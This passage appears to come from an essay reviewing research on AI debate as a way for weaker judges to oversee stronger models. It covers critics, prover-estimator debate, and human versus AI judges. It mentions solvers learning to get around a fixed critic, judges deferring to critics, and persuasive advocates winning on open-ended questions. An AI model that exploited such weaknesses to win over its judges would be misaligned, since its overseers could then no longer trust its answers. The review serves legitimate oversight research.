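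The group expected competition between the two sides to help more than it did. It let the critic search too, picking the most damaging of ten critiques, but this made no detectable difference compared with an ordinary one. In a follow-up comment, one of the researchers said that averaging the judge's scores over many ordinary critiques helped a lot, while picking the harshest added little except in programming debates with rebuttals. A harsh critique chosen from many is itself a selected argument, so the council member may do better to hear several ordinary critics of the bridge than one who has searched for the most damaging objection.

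With so few questions, the experiment could easily have missed a small effect. Its result also seems to conflict with preliminary runs by Kenton and colleagues, in which a critic that did not learn alongside the solver was no better than no critic, perhaps because a solver learns to get around a fixed critic during long training, while 20 solutions are too few to include one that does.

One of Arcadia's examples shows how a critique can win for the wrong reason. A walker starts at the middle of three points in a row and keeps stepping to a neighbouring point at random. Visiting both ends takes five steps on average, but the solver's formula gave six. A weak critique also gave six, so it reported no error, and the judge gave the solution a 59% chance of being correct. A stronger critique gave four and declared the formula wrong, and the judge then gave the solution a 0% chance. Arcadia counts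 this as a successful counterexample, although the critique's arithmetic was also wrong and the judge did not notice.

### What one critique adds

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had a critic read a solution and decide whether to agree with it. They compared this with consultancy in which the solver defended its own solution, and they trained neither the solver nor the critic. Their update, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), reports results for eight combinations of models and subjects. The critic raised the share of correct verdicts by 2.5 to 10.9 percentage points in five of them and made no reliable difference in the other three.

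The first paper found that most of the improvement came from rejecting wrong solutions. The critic helped if it was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. One judge had checked the solution itself in at least 67% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in at most 31% with one. It seems to have left the checking to the critic, which in this case was no better at it than the judge.

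In the combinations where the critic helped, a single critique provided almost all the benefit. Adding rebuttals changed at most 6% of verdicts. On programming problems, a second consultant that used a similar amount of computing did not match the critic, because it added more advocacy but no independent check.

However, judges may simply have been copying a better critic, and Elasky and colleagues suspect that they often did. One of the more capable judges had a recall (the share of cases of a given kind that it identified) of 47% instead of 88% when the critic was wrong. For one pair of models on mathematics problems, the judge did about as well after reading only the solution as after a full debate, and worse after hearing the solver defend it. Part of debate's advantage over consultancy there came from the consultant worsening the judge's performance.

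A commenter on the update objected that a critic who may agree is not a debater, and that the set-up is just a more elaborate way of grading. That seems right, and it limits what we can conclude from the result about rivals who are rewarded for disagreeing. The set-up is closer to the council asking an independent engineer for one opinion on the adviser's report. That opinion is worth asking for if the engineer judges bridges better than the council member does, and if the council member still checks it.

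### A prover-estimator game that taught the players little

Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, tried to train models in prover-estimator debate, in which an estimator assigns probabilities to a prover's subclaims. They used questions about long passages of text and Llama models with one to eight billion parameters, which are very small by current standards. The estimator's probabilities stayed close to 50%, even though it could read the passage. The prover hardly changed during training, and its subclaims often had little to do with the claim they were supposed to support.

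Guan and Hou conclude that the incentives in the theory do not necessarily produce behaviour that models can learn. Their experiment shows that good incentives aren't enough when the players can't break a claim into sensible parts. But they go too far in calling the failure structural rather than a matter of scale, because their debates were short, the verdicts that set the rewards were noisy, and they did not test obfuscated arguments. The theory also requires an estimator with more computing power than the prover, but they started both from the same model.

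### People and AI systems as judges

People and AI judges may respond to debate differently. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debate little-known scientific and technical topics, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Non-expert human judges chose between two statements before and after reading a debate, and their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Among judges who heard from a single consultant instead, accuracy went from about 51% to 49%. The debate group started below the 50% expected from guessing, so chance may have exaggerated its improvement. Even after the debate, more than two in five chose the false statement.

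Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's drop from 85% to 79% was not statistically significant. Combining several human judges in a weighted vote raised accuracy from 46% to 65%, but no method of combining AI judges reliably improved it. In panels of identical AI judges, those in the minority switched to the majority's answer more often when they were right than when they were wrong. This agrees with Zhou's finding that combining judges with the same weaknesses helps little.

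### Questions without a known answer

All these measurements of accuracy depend on knowing the correct answers. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) covered more contentious subjects, COVID-19 and climate, but its judges still had to say whether a factual claim was true or false. The bridge adviser's forecast can also be checked, but the council won't learn the answer for twenty years.

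For moral questions, researchers have mostly measured persuasion. In *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (2025), three models discussed 1,000 everyday dilemmas from an online forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The study examined whether the models reached agreement, which values they appealed to and how speaking order affected whom they blamed, but it could not show whether discussion brought them closer to the right answer. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* acknowledges the same limit in its debates on subjective questions.

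*Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) pitted AI advocates against each other on legal questions before AI judges. The strongest advocate beat the weakest between 63% and more than 90% of the time, depending on the judge. If the client who can afford the better advocate usually wins, the verdict is partly evidence about the client's budget, like the last line on the hired arguer's sheet in the parable of the two boxes.

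Kenton and colleagues warn that judges may find it much harder to tell persuasion from sound reasoning on open-ended questions than in mathematics. Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest training small models on open-ended tasks and using a more powerful judge, kept out of the training, in place of known correct answers. Zhou's results give some reason for caution, because a model three and a half times the size of the one being trained still accepted 77% of the smaller model's wrong answers.

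Zhou's remedy is also hard to apply to moral questions, because it requires an answer that software can match exactly. Zhou leaves open-ended questions to future work. A judge who commits to a moral view first and approves only what agrees with it can learn nothing from the debate. The slaveholder in the earlier example would write down that slavery is permissible and then reject the abolitionist's argument, however good it was.
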